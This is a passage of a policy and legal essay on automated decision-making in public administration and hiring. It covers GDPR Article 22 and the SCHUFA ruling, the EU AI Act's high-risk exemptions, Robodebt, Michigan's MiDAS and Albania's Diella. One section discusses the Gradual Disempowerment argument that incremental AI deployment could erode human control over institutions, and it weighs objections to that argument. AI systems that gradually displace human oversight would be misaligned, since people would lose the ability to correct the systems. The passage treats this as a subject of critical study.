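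Lazar does not count tools that only inform a judge or an agency as intermediaries. His examples of such tools are bail scores and warnings about child abuse. The petition filter is closer to an intermediary because it stands between petitioners and the officer. But Lazar's conditions concern power in general, so they are useful for both kinds of tool. Jørgensen (2023), in *Just Governance and the Right to the Algorithmic City*, concludes from Lazar's lectures that the people who design and manage intermediaries are governing, and should meet the standards that apply to governing.

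### What Canada's register discloses

In a related paper, outlined in MINT Lab's *New Draft*, Lazar adds a publicity requirement. Reasonably competent members of a community must be able to find out whether those with power over them use it legitimately and with proper authority. The Canadian government's register of AI systems, published in November 2025, is one attempt to make such information public.

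Das and colleagues found that the register contains much more information about tools than about the people who control them. Entries list the system's name, purpose, developer and intended results. About a quarter don't specify what data the system uses, and some list only "internal documents". Entries rarely describe how the government trains staff to interpret a tool's output or recognise its failures. Many mention connections to existing databases and ticketing systems without identifying who reviews the results. None of the fields that Das and colleagues list covers a filter's threshold or who can change it.

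The register is more useful for tracing suppliers. Government bodies developed 43% of the systems themselves and outside vendors developed 38%, with Microsoft supplying 46 systems. Several departments have also adopted or adapted CANChat, a chatbot from the broadcasting and telecommunications regulator. A single vendor or department can therefore influence many offices at once. But a shared chatbot doesn't reject anyone, so the figures are not evidence that one filter excludes the same people across the government.

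Das and colleagues conclude that the register offers visibility but no way to contest decisions. Some of the missing details may be in impact assessments or internal manuals, but an applicant would have to know that those documents exist and which one concerns her case.

### Institutions that keep their form

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and co-authors, extends the worry from single offices to whole societies. It argues that ordinary, incremental AI development could erode human influence over the economy, culture and government to the point of catastrophe, even without a single breakthrough or an AI system seizing power. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI does more of the work, that need weakens, while elections, ministries and boards of directors may continue as before.

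The Dutch grants office is a small example of how automation can remove a check on ministers. Once software handles the cases, a minister who wants to apply a cruel rule needs only a few designers, rather than hundreds of officials, some of whom would have softened the rule or complained.

Park suggests that managers may hand over their most contested decisions first, because a software recommendation can settle an argument between departments. If they do this for years, they may grow more dependent on the software and lose the ability to settle such arguments themselves. Park has no data on this idea and leaves it for future research.

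Managers can reconfigure a tool, replace it or stop using it, which makes a permanent loss of control less likely. But the petition office has one officer and would need 20 to read all 1,000 petitions a week without a filter, so it can replace its filter much more easily than it can do without one. The manager also needs a reason to act, and the office's ordinary records don't provide one.

A stronger objection is that most of the influence front-line officials lost in these examples went to designers, vendors and managers. That is a good reason to ask who governs, but it isn't evidence that humans as a whole are losing control. Elected bodies may even gain influence. When officials stopped judging students by their cars, the law that parliament had passed had more influence on their decisions. The argument for gradual disempowerment needs cases in which some people lose influence and no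 one else gains it. Trained models may provide some, since their makers can't predict everything they will do. Lazar says that such a model itself exercises power, although he doesn't think this makes it morally responsible.

*Why do we need social singularity* (2026), a critique of this and a similar scenario, points out that such accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI alongside the gradual loss of human influence. Such accounts also need a reason why people who notice the loss would let it continue. Competition is a plausible one, because an organisation that returns to slower human work may lose to one that doesn't, but this reason is weaker for a public agency with no rivals.

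Researchers could test the claim by tracking what happens after someone objects to a tool, including how long a correction takes and whether outcomes change. The Dutch court rejected the designers' travel-expenses formula, so an outside institution could still overrule the people who wrote the software, at least once a case reached it.

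## When the law treats a score or shortlist as the decision

A person's legal rights can depend on whether software or a human made a decision. An applicant rejected by software may be entitled to an explanation, a human review or both, while one rejected by a human may get neither. Courts and legislators therefore have to define what counts as making a decision, and their definitions differ.

### Article 22 and the word "solely"

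Under Article 22 of the GDPR, people have a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human intervention. An organisation may make such decisions only when it needs to for a contract with the person, when EU or national law authorises it, or when the person has explicitly consented. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The person can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

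Palmiotto traces the rule to a 1995 directive, and its purpose to a fear that officials would hand their responsibility to machines. The word "solely" weakens the rule, because all these protections can stop applying if a human takes the final step, however much of the work the software did.

Under guidelines that European data-protection authorities revised in 2018, Article 22 still applies when a clerk routinely confirms an automated result. Human oversight must be more than token, and the person must have the authority and competence to change the result. The guidelines were less helpful for cases where a person makes the final decision but an earlier score has largely settled it. Palmiotto cites the legal scholar Stefanie Hänold, who concluded that Article 22 provides only limited protection because it doesn't cover profiling that supports a human decision.

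### The SCHUFA judgment

The leading case on such scores is *OQ v Land Hessen*, which the Court of Justice of the EU decided in 2023. It concerned SCHUFA, a private German company that predicts how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to banks and other businesses. A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the court calls OQ, after SCHUFA passed on negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to delete some that she said was wrong.

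SCHUFA told OQ that her score was 85.96% and outlined its method, but refused to disclose the factors it used or their weights, because these were trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions about contracts. Workday and the Home Office have defended their software in much the same way. The data-protection commissioner for the state of Hesse rejected OQ's complaint, and a court in Wiesbaden asked the Court of Justice whether producing the score was itself an automated decision.

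The Court of Justice went through three conditions.

1. There must be a decision. The GDPR doesn't define the word, and the court found it broad enough to include the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness.
2. The decision must be based solely on automated processing. SCHUFA's computers produced the score by profiling, which nobody disputed.
3. It must have legal or similarly significant effects. The Wiesbaden court had found that lenders draw "strongly" on the score, and that an insufficient one leads a bank to refuse the loan "in almost all cases".

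The court concluded that producing a score is a decision under Article 22 when the score plays "a determining role" in whether someone gets credit. The bank employee then acts after the decision has been made, so her involvement can't make it any less automated.

The judges also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would owe OQ no explanation. The bank might owe her one but couldn't give it, because it generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates its scores. In *Mobley v. Workday*, Judge Lin had a similar concern about loopholes, although she was applying American discrimination law.

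Credit scoring remains legal under the ruling, but SCHUFA needs one of the three exceptions for scores that lenders use in this way. The Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that German law provided one, because the relevant statute regulates how businesses use scores but not how agencies produce them.

### What the ruling leaves unclear

The court did not say how strongly a lender has to rely on a score for the score to count as the decision. A bank that refuses 98 of every 100 applicants with a low score presumably meets the test and one that refuses 60 presumably doesn't, but it is unclear whether one that refuses 85 does.

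The refusal rate among low-scoring applicants is also weak evidence of reliance on the score, just as an agreement rate is weak evidence of human control. Suppose two banks each refuse 98 of 100 low-scoring applicants, one automatically and the other after an employee has studied each applicant's finances. The second bank could explain its refusals, so the court's worry about a gap in protection applies less to it, but a judge who looked only at the refusal rates would treat the two banks alike.

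In Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), Nathan Genicot welcomes the ruling but points out that it makes a score's status depend on what the buyer does with it, so the same score can be a decision when one bank uses it and only information when another does. SCHUFA has to tell people about automated decisions before it processes their data, when it may not know how a client will use the score. Employers and insurers also use credit scores, and may weigh them differently. Genicot suggests treating every credit agency's score as a decision. He mentions the US Fair Credit Reporting Act, under which agencies must disclose scores and the main factors that lowered them, however the buyer uses the scores.

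It is also uncertain how far the ruling applies inside a single organisation, because the judges stressed that OQ's case involved three parties. An employer that scores applicants with software it built itself has the information that OQ's bank lacked, so the argument about the gap is weaker. The broad reading of "decision" would still apply, however, and an employer that rents its software may know no more about the scores than the bank did.

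### The state of Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. The new text would have let companies rely on the contract exception even where a human could have made the decision.

Member states' governments, negotiating in the Council of the EU, seem to have dropped the idea. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital-rights network EDRi, reports that the changes to Article 22 appear to have been removed from the Council's first compromise text. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to its *Digital rulebook* (2026). The summaries in The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* and Legal 500's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026) describe many changes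 to the GDPR but none to Article 22.

As of 24 November 2026, the European Parliament had not yet adopted its own position, so negotiations could not begin. Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling therefore still apply unchanged, though the Commission's idea could return during the talks.

### The AI Act's exemption for minor tools

The EU's AI Act regulates products, so how it classifies a tool doesn't depend on who decided a particular case. The Act treats a system as high-risk if its intended purpose is listed in Annex III, which includes recruitment, credit scoring, public benefits and migration. High-risk systems are legal but must meet requirements such as accuracy and human oversight.

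Article 6(3) exempts some tools on this list because they don't materially influence the outcome of a decision. A tool qualifies if it does at least one of the following:

- performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting school applications by the grade applied for;
- improves something a person has already completed, such as the wording of a draft;
- detects patterns in past decisions, such as inconsistencies in a teacher's grading;
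- prepares for an assessment, for example by indexing files.

The exemption excludes tools that profile people. Profiling means using personal data automatically to evaluate someone, for instance by predicting their performance at work, so the exemption doesn't cover most tools that score people.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how it would apply these rules. The Commission published the draft for consultation on 19 May 2026, and no final version appears to have followed by late November. The company that provides a tool will be the first to assess whether the tool qualifies for the exemption.

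Under Article 22, a company may benefit from putting a person at the end of the process, but the Commission takes nearly the opposite approach to human involvement under the AI Act. A provider can't take a tool out of the high-risk category "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement". What people do with the output matters only as evidence that the tool's task is procedural or preparatory. If the tool is high-risk, the company has to provide human oversight.

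The Commission would also assess a system that is split into several programs as a whole. Suppose a vendor sells one program that extracts skills from CVs, another that compares those skills with the job requirements and a third that sorts the results. The vendor might call each program preparatory, but the Commission would treat them as one high-risk system if their joint output materially influences who gets an interview.

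In its recruitment examples, a tool that produces a "top 5 candidates" list is high-risk even though recruiters can override it, because the ranking is a primary input to their decision. The same applies to a background-check tool whose "high risk" label may lead a recruiter to exclude someone before anyone reviews the file. A tool qualifies as high-risk if it appreciably influences the decision, for example by giving some applicants priority.

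By contrast, the Commission would exempt a tool that recognises information in CVs and organises it in a database for recruiters to search. This may be too generous. If the tool fails to recognise a foreign nursing diploma in 30 CVs, a recruiter who searches for qualified nurses won't see those 30 applicants, even though no program has scored or rejected them. A low score would have had the same effect, and the Commission itself writes that analysis which influences access to later stages works as filtering in practice.

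The boundary is hard to find even in the Commission's own examples. In one that it classifies as high-risk, recruiters enter criteria such as years of experience, and the software searches CV databases and other sites and shortlists matching people. A searchable database of parsed CVs could do something very similar. In the draft, the Commission also cites the condition for preparatory tasks but describes the parser's task as narrow and procedural, so it isn't clear which condition it thinks the parser meets. The final version could settle this by requiring providers to measure how often a parser makes a qualified person impossible to find.

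None of these duties applies yet. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the requirements for Annex III systems, including recruitment tools, to 2 December 2027. The requirements for AI in regulated products such as medical devices start on 2 August 2028. A high-risk system already on the market before its date generally falls under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. An employer could keep using an old shortlisting tool outside the new rules for years, even as a competitor that buys a better one has to comply.

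### The UK's test of meaningful involvement

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22. A decision is now solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far profiling was used to reach the decision.

Parliament also relaxed the rules for decisions that meet the definition. An organisation can now make most significant decisions by software alone if it tells people about the decision, lets them respond, offers human intervention and lets them contest the result. Stricter limits remain for decisions that rely on sensitive data, such as health records. For a job applicant, the definition therefore mostly determines whether she gets these safeguards.

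Under a test of meaningful involvement, a decision can count as automated if the ICO's hiring manager only glances at the red files, because the test depends on what she did with a file as well as her place in the process. Employers still have to guess how much reading is enough, and Ben Green, who studies algorithms in government, has argued that people often can't perform the oversight such rules expect of them. British courts may consider the SCHUFA ruling but don't have to follow it, so it is uncertain whether a score that a British lender buys from someone else would itself count as a decision.

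### "Principal basis" and the state laws

The Office of Management and Budget, which oversees US federal agencies, sets a different test in its AI policy. An agency's use of AI is "high-impact" if the output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects on people's rights or safety. The agency must then test the tool before using it, assess its impact and monitor it for harm. AI used in federal employment decisions is presumed to be high-impact, but officials can conclude that a particular use isn't.

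The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human-resources agency, encouraged them to do so on 27 August 2026. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports OPM's view that AI used to help evaluate applicants isn't high-impact in most cases. OPM argues that if an official independently reviews the data, evaluates the logic and adopts the result, that work supplies "the decision's own justification".

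OPM says that a human's presence alone isn't enough, and its three conditions are demanding if officials really meet them. Its general conclusion is less careful, since most of the experiments on recommendations studied people who were free to review the evidence and were still influenced by the recommendations. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told FedScoop that a tool can have a "really significant impact" on an outcome without an agency classing it as high-impact. He was particularly struck that this could include tools that summarise candidates and recommend whom to hire. OPM reminds agencies that a high-impact label does not ban a tool, so the main effect of avoiding the label is to make the tests optional.

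California defines automated decision-making much more narrowly in its privacy regulations than in its employment-discrimination regulations. The privacy regulations, which the state approved in 2025, cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, review it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. Businesses that already use such technology for significant decisions, including hiring, have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The employment-discrimination regulations, in force since October 2025, cover any computational process that makes a decision about an employment benefit "or facilitates human decision making".

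Colorado's AI Act, as the legislature passed it in 2024, covered AI systems that were a "substantial factor" in important decisions. To meet that definition, a system only had to produce output that helped make the decision and could change its outcome. Legislators postponed the law in 2025 before it took effect, so the 2024 wording is useful here mainly as another example of how a law can define which systems it covers.

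### One shortlist of 50

Suppose an employer receives 1,000 applications for a job. Software scores them and sends the best 50 to a hiring manager. She reads all 50 carefully, sometimes disagrees with the scores, and hires one person. She also signs a list rejecting the other 950, whose files she hasn't opened. The table shows how each test would probably apply if the employer were subject to it.

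| Test | The 950 she didn't read | The 50 she read | What depends on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, after SCHUFA | Automated decision | Probably a human decision | Whether the employer needs an exception and must offer safeguards |
| AI Act, draft guidelines | High-risk tool | High-risk tool | The requirements the tool must meet from December 2027 |
| UK, meaningful involvement | Automated decision | Human decision | Notice, human intervention and a chance to contest |
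| US federal agencies, OPM's reading | Unclear | Not high-impact | Testing, impact assessment and monitoring |
| California, privacy | Covered | Not covered, if she understands the scores | Notice, access to information and, in some cases, a right to opt out |
| California, employment | Covered | Covered | Discrimination rules and record-keeping |
| Colorado, 2024 wording | Covered | Covered | Notice, reasons and an appeal |

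Only OPM's reading leaves much doubt about the 950 applicants whose files nobody read. OPM concludes that evaluating applicants usually isn't high-impact because an official independently reviews the data, but no official reviewed anything about these people. An agency that followed the conclusion would skip the safeguards, even though OPM's reasoning implies that they should apply. The reasoning is the better guide, because reviewing 50 files carefully doesn't justify rejecting 950 other applicants.

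The disagreement over the 50 is less troubling than it looks. If the manager gives each of them real consideration, they need a right to reach a human less. But the software may have learned to favour men, which would skew both the shortlist and the scores she sees. It therefore makes sense to apply discrimination and product-safety rules to the tool, however carefully she reads.

Now suppose the employer doesn't want the decisions on the 950 to count as automated, so it tells the manager to open every file. At ten seconds each, this takes her about two hours and 40 minutes. That is hardly long enough to review and analyse anything, so her involvement would probably fail the British and Californian privacy tests. It would also fail OPM's conditions, if an agency took them seriously.

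Reading the 950 low-scoring applications at three minutes each takes 47.5 hours. Suppose she reads them properly, rescues 19 applicants and rejects the other 931. She now has a good claim to meaningful involvement under British law and to human involvement under California's privacy rules. Her position is less clear under the SCHUFA ruling, because 98% of low scores still lead to rejection. If a court took that figure as proof that she draws strongly on the score, a rejection that counts as a human decision in Britain would be an automated one in Germany. She could defend herself by recording her own reasons before she sees the scores.

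The AI Act classification would be the same throughout, because it depends on what the provider intends the tool to do. This makes it harder for an employer to avoid the Act with a superficial review, but it also means that 47.5 hours of careful reading wouldn't change the classification. A rejected applicant couldn't learn from the high-risk label whether anyone had read her file.

### Why the tests disagree

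Palmiotto examines the GDPR and the AI Act through systems used in migration and asylum. She argues that the laws' categories don't fit how organisations use automation, which would explain results like these. In most cases, software takes over parts of a process without replacing the people in it. Anyone looking for a single automated decision has to choose one of those parts, and whether they find such a decision depends on which part they choose.

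In the hiring example, the SCHUFA test concerns the score and how the employer responds to it. The British test and OPM's both concern the person at the end of the process. The AI Act test depends on the tool's purpose, which the provider defines before the employer has received any applications. California's employment rules and Colorado's 2024 wording cover almost any step that contributes to the result. These tests would lead to the same conclusion if a single step determined the result, as in a system that rejects people without any human involvement. They lead to different conclusions about shortlists because several steps contribute to the result.

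Palmiotto proposes to supplement these categories with a classification of the ways automation enters a decision. It is meant to identify which fundamental rights each use puts at risk and which laws for that sector apply, even when the decision as a whole isn't automated. She gives the Dutch childcare-benefits scandal as a reason to look beyond the final decision. The algorithm there did not make that decision, but families still fell into debt and the authorities took more than a thousand children into care.

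Her approach would divide the hiring case into smaller questions. If the parser misreads a diploma, the applicant needs a way to correct the inaccurate data. If the scoring ranks older applicants lower, discrimination law matters, regardless of who signs the rejection. If the threshold stops her file, she needs to know that and have a way to get it read. A court could deal with each of these without first deciding whether the hiring manager or the software rejected her.

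Palmiotto developed the taxonomy from migration cases and invites specialists in other areas of public law to add to it, so an employment lawyer would have to test whether it fits private hiring. The taxonomy also doesn't create rights, so a legislator would still have to decide that someone screened out by a threshold is entitled to a second look. An employer could reasonably object to giving one to all 950.

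The applicant would also need to know which steps the employer had automated. Under the GDPR, her specific right to learn about the software's logic applies only if there was an automated decision, which is the point in dispute. She may therefore have to prove what the software did before she is entitled to an explanation of how it works.

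## Human sign-off compared with direct decision by machine

Some agencies have let software make decisions without human sign-off. Australia and the US state of Michigan both used it to reclaim money from people on benefits, and both later had to refund some of it. Albania has given a program a minister's title, but people still make the decisions.

### Robodebt

Australians on welfare had to report their income every fortnight, while the tax office held yearly figures. In a scheme that became known as Robodebt, the Department of Human Services compared the two to find overpayments going back to 2010. Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful robodebt findings laid bare* explains that the department divided a person's yearly income by 26 and automatically raised a debt if the result didn't match what the person had reported.

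Suppose a student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then claims a benefit for the other 13 fortnights and correctly reports no income. Averaging her A$26,000 over all 26 fortnights gives A$1,000 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$200, she appears to have been overpaid A$400 in each fortnight she claimed, or A$5,200 in total, when she owes nothing. An expert witness to the later inquiry writes in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that averaging assumes steady earnings all year, which is unlikely for students and others without standard full-time hours.

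People could send the department better figures, but some were too ill, disadvantaged or distressed to answer its letters, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. *Accountability and justice*, a report by an Australian Senate committee, estimates that the scheme raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people, and that the government pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million. (Information Age puts the number who received debt notices at 526,000.)

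APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, says the Robodebt scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, yet the government kept it until November 2019. Meanwhile, a tribunal rejected income averaging in many cases. Each ruling settled only one person's debt, so the department could accept it and keep averaging everyone else's income. An American insurer can similarly lose an appeal and keep its rule.

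The government settled a class action and cancelled the debts based on averaging. In 2023 a Royal Commission under Catherine Holmes, a former judge, called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" (quoted by Albanese, in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*). To find out who was responsible, the commission drew on 115 witnesses and more than 958,000 government documents, according to Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). Direct evidence was still so scarce that the commission had to piece events together from emails and briefings. The Australian Public Service Commission found in 2024 that 12 current and former officials had breached their code of conduct.

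### MiDAS

Michigan's system went further by accusing people of fraud. From October 2013 to August 2015, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) searched unemployment claims for signs of cheating and assessed penalties of up to four times the disputed amount. A state lawyer disclosed in a hearing that it also reviewed claims up to six years older, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *'No remedy' for unemployed falsely accused by Michigan's fraud system*.

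The errors came to light through appeals. Michigan Public (2015) reports that a man named Patterson hired a lawyer with $2,000 he had set aside for taxes, and won because there was no evidence of fraud. Steve Gray, who ran a legal project for the unemployed, noticed a surge of such cases around the time the system started. Congressman Sander Levin then pressed for a review.

The agency reviewed two groups of cases, which together come close to comparing decisions made directly by the machine with decisions involving humans in the same system. The table combines figures from the Associated Press (2017) and the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

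| | Decided by computer alone | Some staff involvement |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | About 22,400 | About 28,000 |
| Reviewed by May 2017 | All | 14,454 |
| Fraud findings reversed | 93% | 47.5% |

If the rest of the second group had the same results as the part already reviewed, about 34,000 of some 50,000 findings were wrong or unsupported. The University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) says the system wrongly accused about 40,000 people, but in the agency's figures that number includes everyone whose case came up for review, even people whose findings the agency upheld.

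The reversal rate was about half as high where staff took part. Staff may have caught mistakes or received different cases, and the agency doesn't say what "some level of staff involvement" meant. In 72% of reversals, the agency had averaged a person's wages over a whole quarter, which is Robodebt's mistake over a shorter period. All the other reasons together account for reversals in only about 13% of the cases reviewed. Staff involvement therefore didn't protect people from a bad rule, perhaps because staff didn't question the rule. Some of those reversed findings may have been correct, since the agency dropped them unless an employer supplied weekly figures, and employers often didn't.

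The agency's director was reassigned to "special projects" in January 2017. People who had sued waited nearly nine years for a $20 million settlement.

### Diella

Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella as Albania's minister for public procurement in September 2025. It had started that January as a chatbot that helped people use government services online. Reporter.gr reported at the time that Rama said Diella would manage and award all public tenders. According to the El País article *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa en el que la IA combate* (2026), he has since said the government isn't delegating final decisions to it.

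Nothing made public by mid-November 2026 shows Diella deciding a tender. In May, Rama said experts had written 450 pages of specifications for a procurement system with AI and that the next step was to build it (Albeu's *Ka më shumë akses në kontratat publike*). The economy minister hopes to bring AI into procurement by the autumn of next year, apparently 2027. In November, Rama announced that work on the new system was about to begin. The Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, the government's account of that event, says technology will support every step while humans still make the decisions. Rama also announced a second system, Gjoni, and promised that people would be able to check the process by hand (Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created*).

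Rama controls Diella. The president's decree gave him direct responsibility for it, Tirana Times reports, and AKSHI, the agency that runs it, comes under his office. Prosecutors accuse AKSHI's former director and her deputy of rigging tenders for a criminal group, and a court put both under house arrest in December 2025. Igli Tafa, previously head of the national cybersecurity authority, replaced the director in February 2026. The suspect tenders don't include Diella's development, and by August no court had convicted anyone, according to 24 Ore's *OCCRP*.

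Diella therefore has the title of minister but no formal or effective authority over contracts. This could change if the new system starts to score bids. An official who favours a company could then present the result as the machine's choice, and the people who set the criteria would have more influence than Diella. The opposition asked whom the police would arrest if Diella contributed to a fraud. Under the decree, Rama is politically responsible, but a criminal court would still have to establish who did what.

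### Five points of comparison

The table separates sign-off after a real review from nominal sign-off, where an official approves the output without judging the case.

| | Direct machine decision | Sign-off after a real review | Nominal sign-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility of the automation | High, if the agency admits it | Depends on what the agency discloses | Low, because a person's name is on the outcome |
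| Speed and scale of error | Limited only by the software | Limited by reading capacity | Close to the software's own speed |
| Stopping and reversing | One order stops new cases, but nobody checks a case first | An official can stop a case before it does harm | She could stop it, but has no reason to |
| Blame | Falls on the agency and its leaders, if on anyone | The official answers for her own judgement | Tends to fall on the official |
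| Legal protection | Special safeguards in some countries | Ordinary appeal, with an official's own reasons to contest | Possibly neither the safeguards nor real reasons |

People quickly recognised the automation in both benefit systems. Gray called MiDAS "robo-fraud" while it was still running. But Cigna's patients received denials with doctors' names on them, and it took leaked documents to show how the doctors worked. People can also know that a machine decided without knowing what it did wrong. A fault in importing data often left MiDAS without information it needed, and the Detroit Free Press established this only by obtaining internal records (Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*).

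Australia could have afforded a slower process for Robodebt, where the average claim was about A$4,000. In four years, about 130 caseworkers could have spent two hours on each of the 433,000 people. They would have had to ask for payslips, and many of the debts would then have disappeared.

Michigan stopped automatic fraud findings in August 2015, but was still reviewing old cases two years later. Mistakes are easier to trace in a direct system because the same rule produced most of them, so an agency can search its records for every case where that rule applied. When 50 officials have each made their own mistakes, the cases have no common feature to search for, though there may also be fewer mistakes.

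Legal protection depends largely on the country. People in the EU can rely on Article 22 of the GDPR and the SCHUFA ruling. In Michigan, Levin argued that running a fully automated system broke federal law, but a lawyer for the accused feared that some of them would never have a remedy. Proving that a machine made the decision does little to help people if no court can order repayment.

### The argument that a nominal signature is worse than none

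1. An official who approves outputs without judging them stops few of the software's errors.
2. Her signature makes the outcome look like a human decision, so weaker safeguards apply and fewer people object.
3. When an error comes out, the signature draws blame to her and away from the people who chose and configured the software.
4. Those people then have less reason to fix it.
5. Open automation would produce the same outcomes without these effects of the signature.

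If all five are true, nominal sign-off leaves more errors in place, and for longer, than a machine that decides openly.

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) surveyed 41 policies and found that 20 restrict "solely" automated decisions, 14 stress human discretion and 7 require "meaningful" human input. He argues that none of these approaches works reliably, because people are bad at judging when an algorithm is wrong and automation bias persists even after training. He also finds human oversight contradictory, since agencies adopt algorithms because they predict better than staff and then ask the same staff to catch the algorithms' mistakes.

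This is too strong as a general claim. Green acknowledges that the hotline workers in Allegheny County overrode many errors, and in the later Wisconsin trial the judge did better than the tool would have done alone. But the argument about nominal sign-off depends only on the narrow version of the claim.

In *Liable, but Not in Control?* (2019), Ben Wagner uses the term *quasi-automation* for a system that is automated in all but name, with people added to rubber-stamp its decisions. His examples are self-driving cars, border searches based on passenger records, and social-media moderation. The rules for automated decisions may not apply to such a system, and the rules for human decisions assume a judgement that nobody made. Regulators have partly closed this gap by refusing to count a token signature as human involvement. People may also contest fewer decisions when they believe an official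 made them, but nobody seems to have measured this.

The claim about blame comes from Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), which compares the human operator to the part of a car that crumples in a crash. A car's crumple zone protects the driver, but a *moral crumple zone* protects the technology and its makers, because the blame falls on the nearest person, who had little control. Green gives an example from Detroit, where police arrested a Black man after a false facial-recognition match. The three companies behind the system and the police chief all blamed the investigators, and the chief said that "it wasn't facial recognition that failed". Some of the blame was fair, because the detective had done poor work. But the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and his department's leaders kept it in use.

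The weakest step in the argument is from who gets blamed to whether the system gets repaired. Robodebt had no caseworker to take the blame for each debt, and its leaders still took three years to stop it. Automating openly can also create its own false comfort, as when Rama says that technology has no friends. Before an agency uses a tool, Green wants it to justify the tool in writing, with evidence that the planned human oversight works, and to get public approval. He doesn't conclude that governments should replace human oversight with open automation.

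How much the signature matters could be worked out from three numbers. Let *s* be the share of wrong outcomes that the official stops. Let *a* be the share of wronged people who get an openly automated decision corrected, and *b* the share who do so when an official has signed. Nominal sign-off leaves more errors standing if

s + (1 − s)b < a.

Suppose that *a* is 30% and *b* is 10%. If an official stops 5% of the errors, the total corrected is 14.5%, about half of what open automation would achieve. She would have to stop more than 22% to make up for the appeals her signature discourages. If her signature discourages no appeals, stopping even 1% of the errors is an improvement, provided she doesn't also reverse correct outcomes.

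### What a signature is still worth

An official's veto can be valuable even if she seldom uses it, because others may behave differently when they know she could. In Romer and Rosenthal's model, this is why the setter proposes 8 rather than 10. This effect depends on the chooser being able to tell 8 from 10, which an official who never opens a file can't do. She might still notice something odd without reading the files. If she normally signs 20 fraud findings a week and suddenly gets 500, she has reason to ask why. In Michigan, Gray noticed the surge from outside the agency, and only after people had lost money.

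An official can also refuse, resign, testify or report unasked that something seems wrong. Software keeps logs but does none of these things. In 2017, during Robodebt, a compliance officer named Colleen Taylor warned the head of her department about wrong debts, and she later gave evidence to the Royal Commission. Her warning didn't stop the scheme. Still, much of what the public knows about PxDx and Lavender comes from people who approved their output. The possibility that officials will speak out is probably the best defence of giving them even a nominal role, although it helps the next person more than the one whose case the official signed. It also works only if the law protects officials who do so.

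An institution that keeps the formal power to decide can take back effective control by hiring more readers, showing them the recommendation later, or dropping the tool. But Michigan also took back its decisions after nearly two years in which many cases had no human signature, because the agency had kept formal authority over its software. Recovery is easier when staff still know how to judge a case, and sign-off preserves that skill only if the people signing judge the cases themselves.

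### Danaher on algocracy

In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), the philosopher John Danaher argues that algorithms can threaten the legitimacy of public decisions even when they get the answer right. He uses *algocracy* for government in which algorithms structure and limit what people can do. His argument is roughly that public decisions are legitimate only if the people they affect can take part in the process and understand its reasons. He thinks algorithms are becoming too complex for most people, perhaps for anyone, to follow. He concludes that as governments rely on them more, people understand less and have fewer ways to take part, so the decisions lose legitimacy.

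Danaher thinks outcomes matter, but he compares the problem to rule by experts, which might produce better laws but which people can reasonably reject if they have no way to judge the experts' claims. One reply is that most people don't understand tax law or the evidence for a vaccine either. However, they can find someone who does and can explain it, while nobody can give such an explanation for some trained models.

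The argument doesn't apply equally to all direct machine decisions. Robodebt's formula was a division by 26, which anyone could understand, and this helped critics show that it was wrong. The scheme was illegitimate because it was unlawful and unfair, not because it was too complex. A simple published rule that a machine applies openly may be easier to challenge than an official's private impressions.

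When the software is opaque, a nominal signature doesn't help, because the official can't explain the output any better than the applicant can. The signature makes matters slightly worse by hiding that there is an output to explain. An official who has reached her own view of the file can give reasons that the applicant can understand and dispute, so the argument about opacity has less force against real sign-off. It still applies to any opaque filter that chose which files she received. Danaher considers human review as a remedy but doubts that reviewers can keep up with complex systems. Green's evidence partly supports this doubt.

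### When each arrangement is preferable

Direct decision by machine is better than human sign-off when a published rule settles the case and the agency has reliable records of the facts the rule needs, such as a date of birth or whether a fee was paid. The agency should tell people that a machine decided, be able to undo a mistake before it does serious harm, and give anyone who objects a prompt review by someone who can change the outcome. It should also check a random sample of cases, because many people never object. These conditions are easiest to meet when the software can only approve applications and sends the ones it can't approve to an official.

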